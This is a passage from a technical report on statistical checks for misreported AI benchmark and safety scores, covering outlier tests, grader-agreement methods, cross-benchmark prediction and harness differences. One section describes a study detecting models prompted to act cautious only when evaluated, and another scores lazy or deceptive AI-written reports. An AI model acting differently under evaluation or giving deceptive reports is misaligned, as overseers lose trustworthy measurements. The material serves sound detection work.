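The median, the middle result when all are put in order, is much harder to distort. The next table shows what happens as evaluators 7, 6 and 5 join the developer in reporting 90%.

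| False results | Average | Median | Grubbs' statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4% | 80% | 2.04 |
| 2 | 82.4% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 83.7% | 80% | 1.13 |
| 4 | 85.1% | 90% | 1.33 |

The median stays at 80% until four of the seven results are false. As long as fewer than half are false, the middle result either is honest or lies between honest ones. The 2f + 1 limit for exact results therefore also holds approximately for noisy ones. With three or four false results, the result furthest from the average is evaluator 2's honest 77%, so an analyst who removed the most extreme score would remove that one.

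CCQM puts the median's uncertainty about 20% to 25% above that of better robust averages, which give a result less weight the farther it is from the others. But it says those averages need about seven results to be worthwhile, and few AI claims receive that many evaluations.

The median estimates the true value well but doesn't show which results are false. Ellison's method does both, treating each result separately. It divides each gap between that result and another by the gap's standard error, then takes the median of these ratios. The developer's 90% is 2.8 to 5.2 standard errors from the outside results, with a median of 4.0. This exceeds 2.09, Ellison's 5% threshold for the largest of seven such medians. No outside result has a median above 1.24.

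When evaluator 7 also reports 90%, both false results still score 4.0, because each disagrees with five of the other six. The method fails when a third evaluator reports 90%, because half of each honest result's comparisons are then with false results, and all seven scores exceed the threshold.

### The largest consistent subset

Another approach is to identify which results could all have been reported honestly. In *The evaluation of key comparison data*, Cox (2007) proposes finding the largest consistent subset, meaning the largest group of results that passes the chi-squared test. If several groups of that size pass, the one with the smallest χ² is chosen. Cox applied the method to comparisons of length, temperature and ionising radiation.

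In the original example, the seven results together fail the χ² test, so the analyst tries each group of six. Only the group without the developer's result passes. Every other group has a χ² of at least 31, far above the threshold of 11.1. If two results are 90%, no group of six passes, and of the 21 groups of five, only the one containing just the honest results does. The method also finds the honest results when three are false. With four matching false results, however, the largest consistent subset is the four false ones.

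Because the method relies on the chi-squared test, it also misses moderate misreports. If the developer had claimed 85%, all seven results would have passed, and the largest consistent subset would have included the false result.

Under CCQM's guidance, analysts should reject no more than 20% of the results as outliers, which means only one of seven. This rule would stop them from discarding both false results in the second example, but it is a reasonable safeguard because when several results are inconsistent, the problem may be the standard errors. Ellison found that five of the thirteen conductivity results disagreed with the majority, and noted that generally understated uncertainties could produce much the same pattern.

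None of these methods proves that an outlier is wrong. CCQM notes that a correct value can look anomalous among poorer measurements, and calls for evidence of a mistake before treating a result as erroneous. If six evaluators used a harness that cut answers short and the developer used one that didn't, the developer's outlying score could be the only correct one.

### Testing for unusual variation

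An evaluation can have a normal average and still contain a fault. Suppose evaluator 4's four batches came out at 70%, 74%, 86% and 90%. They average 80%, so neither Grubbs' test nor the largest-consistent-subset method would flag the evaluation. But batches of 100 requests should typically vary by only about 4 points. Perhaps the developer switched models halfway through the test.

Cochran's test is designed to detect an evaluator whose results vary unusually widely. It divides the largest variance (the squared standard deviation) by the sum of all the evaluators' variances. Evaluator 4's variance is 91. If only chance affects the others, the developer's variance should be about 9 and the other five should be about 16 each. The ratio is then 0.50, just above the 5% significance threshold of 0.48 for seven evaluators with four batches each.

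't Lam notes in *Scrutiny of variance results for outliers* that ISO 5725, an international standard on measurement accuracy, recommends Cochran's test, but that the test requires equal numbers of runs from each evaluator and detects only variances that are too large. The standard's 2019 edition allows alternatives that perform similarly, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards. For wine laboratories, OIV's *Collaborative Study* uses Bartlett's test to detect both large and small variances, with at least five values from each laboratory, and then Cochran's test to confirm that one laboratory's results vary more than the others'. A small variance can also be suspicious, because people who invent data often make it too regular.

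Cochran's test would not catch the developer's misreport if all four of the developer's batches were about 10 points too high, because raising every batch by the same amount changes their average but not the variation among them.

### Estimating the truth and the errors together

Published totals leave out how each evaluator graded each answer. Suppose several evaluators each grade the same 1,000 answers as refusals or compliance, and 800 are refusals. The developer's grader recognises every refusal but also counts half of the 200 compliant answers as refusals, so it reports a refusal rate of 90%. With the individual grades, an analyst could find this fault even if nobody knew the correct labels.

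The standard method comes from A. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979 for doctors judging patients' records. It estimates the correct labels and each grader's error rates together:

1. Start by treating the majority's label for each answer as correct.
2. Calculate how often each grader mislabels refusals, and how often it mislabels compliance.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is a refusal, giving more weight to reliable graders.
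4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose refusal and compliance are equally common, two graders are each right 70% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. The two weaker graders call an answer a refusal and the strong one calls it compliance. If the answer is a refusal, the chance of these grades is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.0245. If it is compliance, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.0855. There is therefore a 78% chance that the answer is compliance, even though the majority called it a refusal.

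With two possible labels, the method needs at least three graders. Three graders can produce eight patterns of grades, and their frequencies provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of refusals and two error rates for each grader. Two graders provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

The method assumes that graders make independent errors once the correct label is given, and its estimates can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose two graders use the same software, always agree, and are right 80% of the time, while a third is right 90% of the time with independent errors. Independent graders who sometimes erred would sometimes disagree, so the best explanation under the method's assumption is that the matching pair never errs. The method would therefore rate the pair as 100% accurate and the third grader, who is actually the most accurate, as 74% accurate,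 which is how often the third agrees with the pair. This helps explain why the method recovered so little of the accuracy that Kohli's nine AI judges lost through correlated errors.

### Checks that need no answer key

If two graders label an answer differently, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not they are independent. The developer's grader and a perfect one would disagree on 100 of the 1,000 answers. That disagreement alone means their error rates add up to at least 10%, so they can't both be more than 95% accurate.

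In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested three models with Garak, an open-source tool that attacks a model with harmful prompts and counts the successes. Garak's own graders, which mostly look for fixed phrases, and an AI grader judged the same answers. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In the worst category they disagreed on 97% of answers, so at least one method was wrong on at least 48.5% of them.

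Erez and colleagues used another AI model to decide which grader was right. They report that replacing unreliable graders raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Accuracy here mainly means agreement with that model, although they also checked it against human labels.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. The method lists every combination of accuracies that could have produced the observed labels. Suppose a grader labels four of ten answers as refusals and six as compliance. Without those totals, there are 286 possible combinations of the number of true refusals, correctly labelled refusals and correctly labelled compliant answers. With them, there are 35. For example, if seven answers were really refusals and only one of the six compliance labels was right, the other five compliance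 labels were given to refusals. The grader must then have labelled the remaining two refusals correctly, which rules out any combination with seven true refusals, one correct compliance label and three correct refusal labels.

An evaluator can turn this into an alarm by setting a minimum accuracy and checking whether all the graders could meet it. Corrada-Emmanuel tries the alarm on 25 comparisons between chatbots' answers, where graders choose answer A, answer B or a tie. A panel of researchers chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times. GPT-4 chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times.

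Could both graders be more than two-thirds accurate on every label? GPT-4 chose a tie only three times, so there could be at most four true ties. By the same reasoning, there could be at most five true As, because GPT-4 chose A four times, and at most 14 true Bs, because the researchers chose B ten times. That makes 23, but there were 25 comparisons. At least one grader therefore falls short on at least one label, whatever the correct answers are. (Corrada-Emmanuel puts the limit at 46%, which is too low. An answer key with six As, 15 Bs and four ties would allow both graders to be at least two-thirds accurate on every label.)

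The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault, and it doesn't go off when graders agree on wrong answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) compares the approach to error-correcting codes that can detect only some errors. Graders can also disagree because the question has no correct answer, for instance if people define refusal differently.

### What three independent graders make possible

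If three graders make independent errors, their agreements are enough to calculate how accurate each one is. The calculation is simplest when each grader is equally accurate on refusals and compliance. Let g₁ and g₂ be two graders' accuracies and a₁₂ the share of answers on which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a₁₂ = g₁g₂ + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)

This rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2g₁ − 1)(2g₂ − 1). Combining the equations for all three pairs gives

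(2g₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.64, so grader 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for grader 2 and 70% for grader 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the agreement rates equally well, so we still have to assume that the graders are better than chance.

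The calculated accuracy can also show that an assumption is false. If the three agreement rates were 90%, 90% and 80%, grader 1's accuracy would come out as 102%, which is impossible. Either the errors are correlated, the graders are better on one label than the other, or the sample is too small for exact results.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) gives a more general solution that allows different accuracies for the two labels. It uses the frequency of each of the eight patterns of grades to derive a quadratic equation for the share of items with each label. Corrada-Emmanuel tried it on three tests of 1,000 items, 400 with one label and 600 with the other.

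On an artificial dataset, the solution estimated 362 items instead of 400, and every estimated accuracy was within 5 points of the true one. Treating the majority's labels as correct overstated the accuracies by 6 to 10 points. On an income test, the equation had no real solution, which correctly indicated that the errors were correlated. On another income test, it gave 211 items instead of 400, with no such obvious sign of a problem. An impossible answer is therefore good evidence of correlated errors, but a possible answer is only weak evidence that the errors are independent.

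### Scoring evaluators by shared information

The methods for grades don't work directly on written reports, such as evaluators' descriptions of how a model behaved. One alternative scores each evaluator by how much information their reports share with other evaluators' reports on the same material. Evaluators who read the same transcript should mention some of the same details, so one who didn't read it, or who distorted it, should share fewer of those details with the others.

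*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) measures this by showing an AI model pairs of reports and asking whether both describe the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognises minus the share of mismatched pairs it wrongly accepts. If it recognises 90% of matching pairs and accepts 20% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.7.

This scoring method is appealing because, in theory, distorting a report never improves its score. The data processing inequality implies that someone who rewrites a report without consulting the source again can't increase the information it shares with other reports on that source.

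Robertson and Koyejo published their predictions before running a test on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each dataset, they prompted an AI model to follow about 30 strategies, some faithful to the source and others problematic (lazy or deceptive). They predicted that the average scores of the two groups would differ by more than half a standard deviation. The prediction held on all ten datasets, with differences of 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations. When they used the same AI model to judge which report was better, the difference exceeded half a standard deviation on nine datasets if the model was given the source, but on only four if it wasn't. On peer reviews, the judge without the source rated the problematic reports higher.

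The score was less accurate on individual items. For translations and summaries, a pair of faithful reports scored higher than a pair with one problematic report 70% to 77% of the time. For peer reviews, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing. On one dataset, Robertson and Koyejo also disguised the reports with edits such as changed capitalization and added padding. The score still ranked pairs correctly at least 70% of the time, while the accuracy of the judge that had the source fell to between 54% and 67%.

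Robertson and Koyejo preregistered only part of this study. They later expanded it from three datasets to ten, merged four groups of strategies into two, and added the analysis of individual items. They had predicted that performance would fall steadily as reports became shorter relative to the source, but it peaked at intermediate lengths.

The main weakness for finding misreports is that a false report can share much of its information with honest ones. Peer reviews written under a strategy called "result manipulation" averaged 0.893, compared with 0.901 for faithful reviews. Summaries that added conspiracy theories scored 0.623, almost as high as the 0.636 for summaries written by people. An evaluator could also raise its score by filling a report with details from the source, even if the report's conclusions were false.

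Numerical scores have a similar problem. If an evaluator adds 10 points to every score it reports, its results share as much information with other evaluators' results as before, because anyone who knew about the addition could subtract it. Information-based scoring may therefore help detect evaluators who didn't do the work, but it can miss consistent inflation completely.

### Checking a single report's arithmetic

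A reader with only one report can still check whether its numbers are possible. A model that answers 198 questions once can get 138 right (69.7%) or 139 right (70.2%), but it can't score 70.0%. There are 199 possible scores and 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, so about four in five invented percentages would fail the check. Psychologists apply a version of this check, called the GRIM test, to published averages.

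The check stops working once there are enough answers to make every rounded percentage possible. That happens at about 100 answers for whole percentages and 1,000 for percentages with one decimal place. A developer that averages eight runs of 198 questions has 1,584 answers, so any score with one decimal place is possible. Partial credit and omitted questions also change which scores are possible, so an accusation is premature until both are ruled out.

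A reader can also check the error bar. If each of n independent questions is simply right or wrong, and p is the share that are right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the developer's 90% on 400 requests, the standard error is 1.5 points. A stated standard error of 0.5 points would require 3,600 independent requests. The developer may have run the same 400 requests about nine times and treated every answer as independent, which understates the error if the claim is about harmful requests in general. A stated margin of 3 points is fine if it is a 95% margin, which is about twice the standard error. Larger error bars can also be legitimate if the requests are related.

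If the report gives results for separate batches, those results should vary about as much as chance predicts. Suppose the developer's four batches of 100 requests gave 89%, 90%, 90% and 91%. If the requests were independent and the true rate were 90%, the results would be this close together only about 3% of the time. That justifies asking for the individual answers, but it doesn't prove misreporting, because batches that reuse the same requests vary less.

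All of these checks take little effort, but they catch only careless mistakes and fabrications. A developer that wants to claim a false 90% can easily report matching figures, such as 360 refusals out of 400 and a standard error of 1.5 points. A real score chosen as the best of 27 runs will also pass.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data required | Fewest evaluators | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
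| Chi-squared test | Totals and standard errors | 2 | Unrealistic standard errors; moderate misreports |
| Grubbs' test | Totals | 3 | Two matching false results |
| Cochran's test | Equal numbers of repeated runs | 3 | Steady inflation |
| Median | Totals | 3 | Half or more of the results being false |
| Ellison's pairwise medians | Totals and standard errors | 4, to tolerate one false result | Nearly half of the results being false |
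| Largest consistent subset | Totals and standard errors | 3, to identify one false result | A matching false majority; moderate misreports |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Grades for the same items | 3 | Shared errors |
| Logical alarm | Grades, or totals for each label | 2 | Agreement on wrong answers |
| Exact solution for independent graders | Two-label grades for the same items | 3 | Shared errors that still give a possible answer |
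| Information-based scoring | Several reports on the same sources | 2, or 3 to suggest which is at fault | Consistent inflation; copied detail |
| Arithmetic checks | One score and the number of questions | 1 | Invented numbers that are possible; selective reporting |

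## Checking a reported score against the model's other scores

Most published scores come from a single evaluator, so readers have no second result for the same property, but they can compare a score with the model's scores on other tests. A near-perfect score on graduate-level science is suspicious if the same model is mediocre at coding, mathematics and general knowledge.

### Why different tests can check one another

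Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. These scores fill only 23.3% of a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then asked how many numbers per model it takes to reproduce the table.

About two numbers per model were enough to summarize its scores. When known scores were hidden and predicted from the rest, the error was smallest with two numbers per model and grew with more. In smaller tables without gaps, two numbers accounted for 91% to 98% of the variation among models. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gapless table with the most benchmarks (13) contained only six models, and a few numbers can always describe six models fairly well.

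The first number is roughly general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second shows whether a model is relatively better at coding and long documents or at competition mathematics and searching the web. These two numbers are the unknowns x in the earlier equation y = Ax + e, so k = 2. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a third number may be needed as new models appear.

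### Predicting a missing score

Their predictor, BenchPress, fills in the empty cells in four steps:

1. Stretch the percentage scale near its ends, so that going from 90% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 59%.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and the same spread as every other benchmark's.
3. Make a first guess from the averages, then correct it with two numbers for each model (x₁ and x₂) and two weights for each benchmark (a₁ and a₂).
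4. Convert the result back to an ordinary score.

The formula in the third step is

predicted score = model's average + benchmark's average − overall average + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

BenchPress estimates both the weights and the models' numbers. It starts with random values, solves for the models' numbers while holding the weights fixed, then solves for the weights while holding the models' numbers fixed, and repeats. A penalty on large values makes it less likely to fit noise.

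Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden benchmark scores from models' other scores, and half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the published score. Guessing each benchmark's average gave a typical error of about 10 points. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the prediction error was 4.4 points. They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only earlier models and five of each new model's own scores. The typical error was 4.8 points, which is a slight underestimate because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions.

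Some of the misses are much larger, so to be right 95% of the time, BenchPress has to give a range about 35 points wide, or 18 points either side of its prediction. It also can't reliably predict a model's scores unless the table includes another model with a similar pattern of strengths. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models most similar to the target, the error rose significantly. Removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect.

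### How many separate signals a set of tests carries

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure the overlap among tests directly. They split the variation among models into unrelated components and let λᵢ be the share that component i accounts for. The effective dimensionality is then

1 / Σλᵢ²

The effective dimensionality is 1 if one component accounts for all the variation in scores, and 2 if two components account for half each. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, reports six scores for each model, but their effective dimensionality across 4,576 models is only 1.7. The largest component accounts for 75.6% of the variation, which is enough by itself to keep the effective dimensionality below 1.75.

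Sha and Zhao treat the measure as an upper bound, because data on right and wrong answers make tests look more varied than they are. BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, scored 29 on this measure, but only about eight of its components were larger than chance would produce.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample, ranging from 1.5 to 2.2 across seven subgroups of the leaderboard. Scores on MATH (mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning) rose together across all 4,576 models, but in a selection of 188 better-known models, those with higher MATH scores tended to have lower MuSR scores. An analyst who learned the relationship from the whole leaderboard could therefore easily accuse an honest developer in the smaller group of misreporting. Learning the relationship from models similar to the one being checked is safer.

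Two of the six tests, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. This overlap helps with checking claims, because a false score on one test will stand out against the score on the other. Sha and Zhao see it as a defect in the ranking, since averaging all six tests counts the same ability twice. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions precisely, are the hardest to check against the other five because IFEval adds the most new information to the leaderboard.

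### Three scores to detect, four to identify

If two unknowns determined every score exactly, the k + f and k + 2f rules would apply with k = 2. Three scores would be enough to detect one false score, and four to identify it. BenchPress also uses each model's average, so its formula would strictly have k = 3, which raises the numbers to four and five. Major releases now often come with 40 or more scores, far above these minimums.

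The choice of tests still matters. Suppose a developer reports only BBH, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. A false BBH score will conflict with the MMLU-Pro score, because those two tests measure nearly the same thing. But together they don't determine the second unknown, so a false IFEval score won't conflict with either of them. The lone coding test had the same problem, since no other score could check it.

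The more serious difficulty is that two numbers don't determine a model's scores exactly. Correctly reported scores differ from the predicted ones by several points, so the check can detect a false score only if it differs by more than that.

### From a reported score to a standardised residual

The simplest version of this check uses one test to predict another. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified (coding) and GPQA Diamond (science) for 34 models from ten developers. The line that fits them best is

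GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

The models typically fall 8.2 points from this line, and the 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either side of it. Five models released after Amin fitted the line all fell inside that interval.

Suppose a developer reports 60% on SWE-bench Verified and 95% on GPQA Diamond.

1. The predicted GPQA score is 0.513 × 60 + 46.4, or 77.2%.
2. The residual, the reported score minus the predicted one, is 17.8 points.
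3. The standardised residual is the residual divided by its typical size, 17.8/8.2, or about 2.2.

The reported score is just outside the interval, so an analyst would flag it. Only about 3% of honestly reported scores should fall this far out. But the calculation doesn't show which score, if either, is wrong. The GPQA score may be too high, the SWE-bench score may be too low, or both scores may be accurate.

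Real models can score many points from the line without being statistical outliers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 91.3% on GPQA Diamond, putting it 3.4 points above the line, with a standardised residual of 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, the furthest below in Amin's data, but its standardised residual was only −1.6. Amin flags any model more than 10 points from the line for a closer look. This threshold is reasonable for spotting unusual models, but it would be a poor test for misreporting, because about 22% of honest models would fail it.

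By the earlier formula, the smallest misreport this check can detect with 80% power is 2.8 × 8.2, or about 23 points. One outside evaluation of GPQA Diamond with a standard error of 2.8 points can detect a misreport of 7.8 points with the same power. If developers added 10 points to the GPQA scores of models that scatter around the line by the usual amount, the check would flag fewer than a quarter of them. The check is even less likely to detect a false SWE-bench score, because adding 10 points to that score changes the predicted GPQA score by only about 5.

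For the best models, the check can't catch an inflated GPQA score. Once a model scores above 73% on SWE-bench Verified, the top of the interval for its GPQA score is above 100%, so even a perfect score wouldn't be flagged. The five best coding models in Amin's data all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, avoid impossible predictions by replacing the straight line with an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 100%. They fitted one curve to each of 148 benchmarks using 5,371 scores that developers had reported. Their standardised residual has the same form as the one above, but each benchmark has its own typical residual. They use the standardised residual to combine scores into a ranking, but it would also help an analyst look for misreports, since a gap of 10 points is more surprising on a predictable benchmark than on an erratic one.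 The analyst should leave the suspect score out when estimating the model's ability, because a false score would pull the prediction towards itself, as an outlier does in Grubbs' test.

More tests also help when some of them closely resemble the suspect one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate how reliable each BenchPress prediction was. For the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, the typical error was 1.8 points. If those errors followed a bell curve, their standard error would be about 2.7 points, nearly the same as for one outside evaluation of GPQA Diamond. Depending on the score, cross-checking can therefore be anything from a serious test to almost useless.

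### Honest reasons for a large residual

A model may fall off the line because its developer specialised it, not because a score was misreported. Amin found that Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points below the line, meaning they were better at coding than their science scores would suggest, while Google's averaged 5.5 points above it. Comparing a model with the same developer's earlier models would allow for specialisation, but it would also hide inflation if the developer has always inflated the same score.

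A new training method can also change the relationship between tests. DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above the line to 4.7 below it over four releases, and Amin infers from the scores that a change in the company's training caused the shift. Predictions for new models are less accurate when they are based only on older models. A real breakthrough may therefore look much like a misreport at first, because no earlier model resembles it.

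Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. GPT-5.4's residual rose by 7.8 points when the model used more computing power for each answer, with no change to its weights. If a developer uses a high-compute setting for one test and an ordinary one for another, the scores may conflict even though both are accurate.

Finally, the test's answer key or scoring software may be wrong. If so, other models that behave similarly should also have large residuals on that test, which an analyst can easily check.

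About two of every 40 true scores will also fall outside their 95% intervals by chance. A large residual is therefore a reason to rerun that test first, but it is much too weak as evidence to support an accusation.

### When the developer supplies every score

Suppose a model's true scores are 60% on SWE-bench Verified and 77% on GPQA Diamond, which fall almost exactly on Amin's line. The developer reports 70% and 82%. The line predicts 82.3% on GPQA Diamond for a model that scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified, so the false scores fit as well as the true ones did.

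Comparing a model's scores with each other catches a developer that inflates one score and leaves the others unchanged, but not one that inflates them all consistently. To inflate them consistently, a developer can decide how capable it wants the model to appear, calculate the scores that such a model would get, and publish those with a little noise added. Under the counting rules, no number of tests is enough to detect this, because the developer controls all N results (f = N).

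The predictions also rely largely on scores reported by developers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that about four in five scores in their table come from model providers' own materials, and most of Amin's scores are self-reported too. If every developer inflated its GPQA score by 5 points, the trend would include the inflation, and a new model whose score was reported accurately would appear to fall below it. *DualEval* (2026) tested a milder version of this problem by planting false results in coding, mathematics and other data and looking for unusually large residuals. The search worked best when the expected scores came from clean data. When they came from data that included the false results, the search still did better than chance but missed more of them, because the fit had partly adapted to them.

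Some scores therefore have to come from outside the developer. If prediction were exact, two outside scores on sufficiently different tests would determine both unknowns, and every other claim would have to be consistent with them. Because prediction is inexact, more are needed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the five cheap tests that best predict the rest of a model's scores and chose GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, Aider Polyglot (coding) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics). Predictions from these five scores had a typical error of 4.55 points. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the tests and measured the error on the same table, and again counted the known scores as perfect.

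An outside evaluator could run five such tests, use the results to predict the developer's other 35 or so scores, and rerun the few tests with the largest residuals. If the developer had raised all its scores together, they would be inconsistent with the five outside results. The evaluator should vary the five tests between models, because developers would otherwise have a reason to train especially for them.

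### Whether safety scores share enough structure

Safety scores seem to be harder to check this way. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest neighbour. The lowest figure, 0.62, is for a general safety suite, whose closest neighbour is a coding test. Predicting one test from another leaves √(1 − r²) of the original spread among models unexplained, where r is the correlation between the two tests.

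| Score to check | Checked against | Correlation | Spread left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benchmark | Its closest neighbour | 0.97 | 24% |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | SORRY-Bench (the same) | 0.89 | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 69% |
| General safety suite | HumanEval (coding) | 0.62 | 78% |

The first row is probably too favourable, because some of those correlations rest on as few as five models.

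The second row comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, in which Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined eight safety benchmarks. Among 134 models with complete results, a single factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that merely looked harmful. A developer that claims excellent results on both kinds of request is therefore making an unusual claim, which may deserve an outside test.

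With k = 3, the rules require four scores to detect one false score and five to identify it. Eight benchmarks may still be too few to identify a false score, because only two of them mainly measure truthfulness. If each benchmark depended on a single factor, a false score on one of those two would conflict with the other, but none of the other six scores could show which was wrong. Comparing the four refusal-strictness scores would be enough to identify a false one among them.

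Desai and colleagues found less consistent relationships between benchmark scores. Benchmarks for the same capability ranked models similarly, but those for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero. Some safety benchmarks correlated with capability instead. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of a reasoning test than to those of other bias tests. An analyst could use reasoning scores to check whether a BBQ score was plausible, but would learn little about whether the model was biased.

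Other studies disagree about whether a model's tendencies to refuse different kinds of harmful request are related, even within a single benchmark. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that one factor dominated refusals on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, so models that refused one kind of harm usually refused the others. But *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) concluded that HarmBench's total score combines several behaviours that aren't necessarily correlated. Two models with the same HarmBench score can therefore have different weaknesses, which makes the total a poor guide to other refusal scores. For AI agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found no shared safety factor that clearly exceeded chance, but it compared only 18 models, too few to rule one out.

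On balance, refusal scores can provide a rough check on similar refusal scores, but there is little basis for using them to check a broader claim that a model is safe.

Claims about dangerous abilities may be easier to check, because these are capabilities too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table includes CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. CyberGym scores rise with general capability, as do the other scores in the table, so a very low score for an otherwise strong model would stand out. The developer might have deliberately removed the ability or made too little effort to test for it.

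The same reasoning can work within a single safety test, by comparing a model's answers to easy and hard items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only for certain requests. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as a model refusing requests that few models refuse while complying with ones that most refuse. With a false alarm rate of 10%, this method caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only for certain requests. It caught only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, because they looked like models that really were more cautious. Comparing each model with an earlier measurement of its own behaviour caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout, but this requires a trustworthy earlier measurement.

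## Settling a disagreement between evaluations

Statistical tests can show that results conflict, and sometimes which one is the outlier, but they don't explain the conflict. Honest evaluators often get different scores because they measured slightly different things. When a gap looks too large to be chance, an investigator should therefore rule out the innocent explanations before suspecting a false report. A sensible order is:

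1. Did the evaluators test the same version of the model?
2. Did they use the same questions?
3. Did they use the same harness and give the model the same budget of time, tokens and reasoning effort?
4. Did they score the answers by the same rule?
5. Did they treat failed runs and cheating in the same way?

Models, questions and harnesses can usually be compared by checking each evaluator's settings. Comparing scoring rules and the treatment of cheating may require reading what the model did, which takes longer. Comparing scoring rules is also of little use if the answers came from different models. If all five match and the results still differ, a false report becomes a serious possibility.

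### The same model and the same questions

The first check settled the dispute over Maverick's leaderboard rank, because Meta had submitted one model and released another. Evaluators can detect such a mismatch with the method in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies a model from the distribution of its one-token answers to everyday questions and uses at most a few hundred output tokens. Like the identity tests described earlier, it needs a reference copy that the evaluator trusts.

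Evaluators also need to record which company hosted a downloadable model. Epoch AI compared hosts and found that, in the most extreme case, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through two hosts and below 40% through two others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Evaluators using the same benchmark don't always run all of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but OpenAI ran only 477 of them for o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI reports running 484 in its *SWE-bench Verified*. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 must be between 66.8% (if it would fail every missing task) and 71.4% (if it would solve them all), so the missing tasks can't explain a 10-point gap.

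Two evaluators can disagree about an agent's score because they used different versions of a benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the agents' ranking, so evaluators using different versions would still mostly agree about which agents were better.

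### The same harness and budget

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that the player has to work out without instructions. The organisation behind the benchmark had run the model with two different harnesses and published both scores, 99.9% and 62.7%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

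| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness causes the gap between the two headline scores. The scores also differ in reasoning effort, since 62.7% comes from the maximum setting and 99.9% from the high one, but the harnesses still differ by 36 points when both use maximum effort and by 45 when both use high. Spending doesn't explain the gap either, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every level.

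Both scores are correct. The lower one measures how Astra does through the same minimal interface as its competitors, and the higher one measures how it does with its developer's own tools. The 99.9% would mislead only a reader who compared it with the scores of models tested on the Standard harness. A third evaluator could not have settled the disagreement, because its score would have depended on which harness it picked. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

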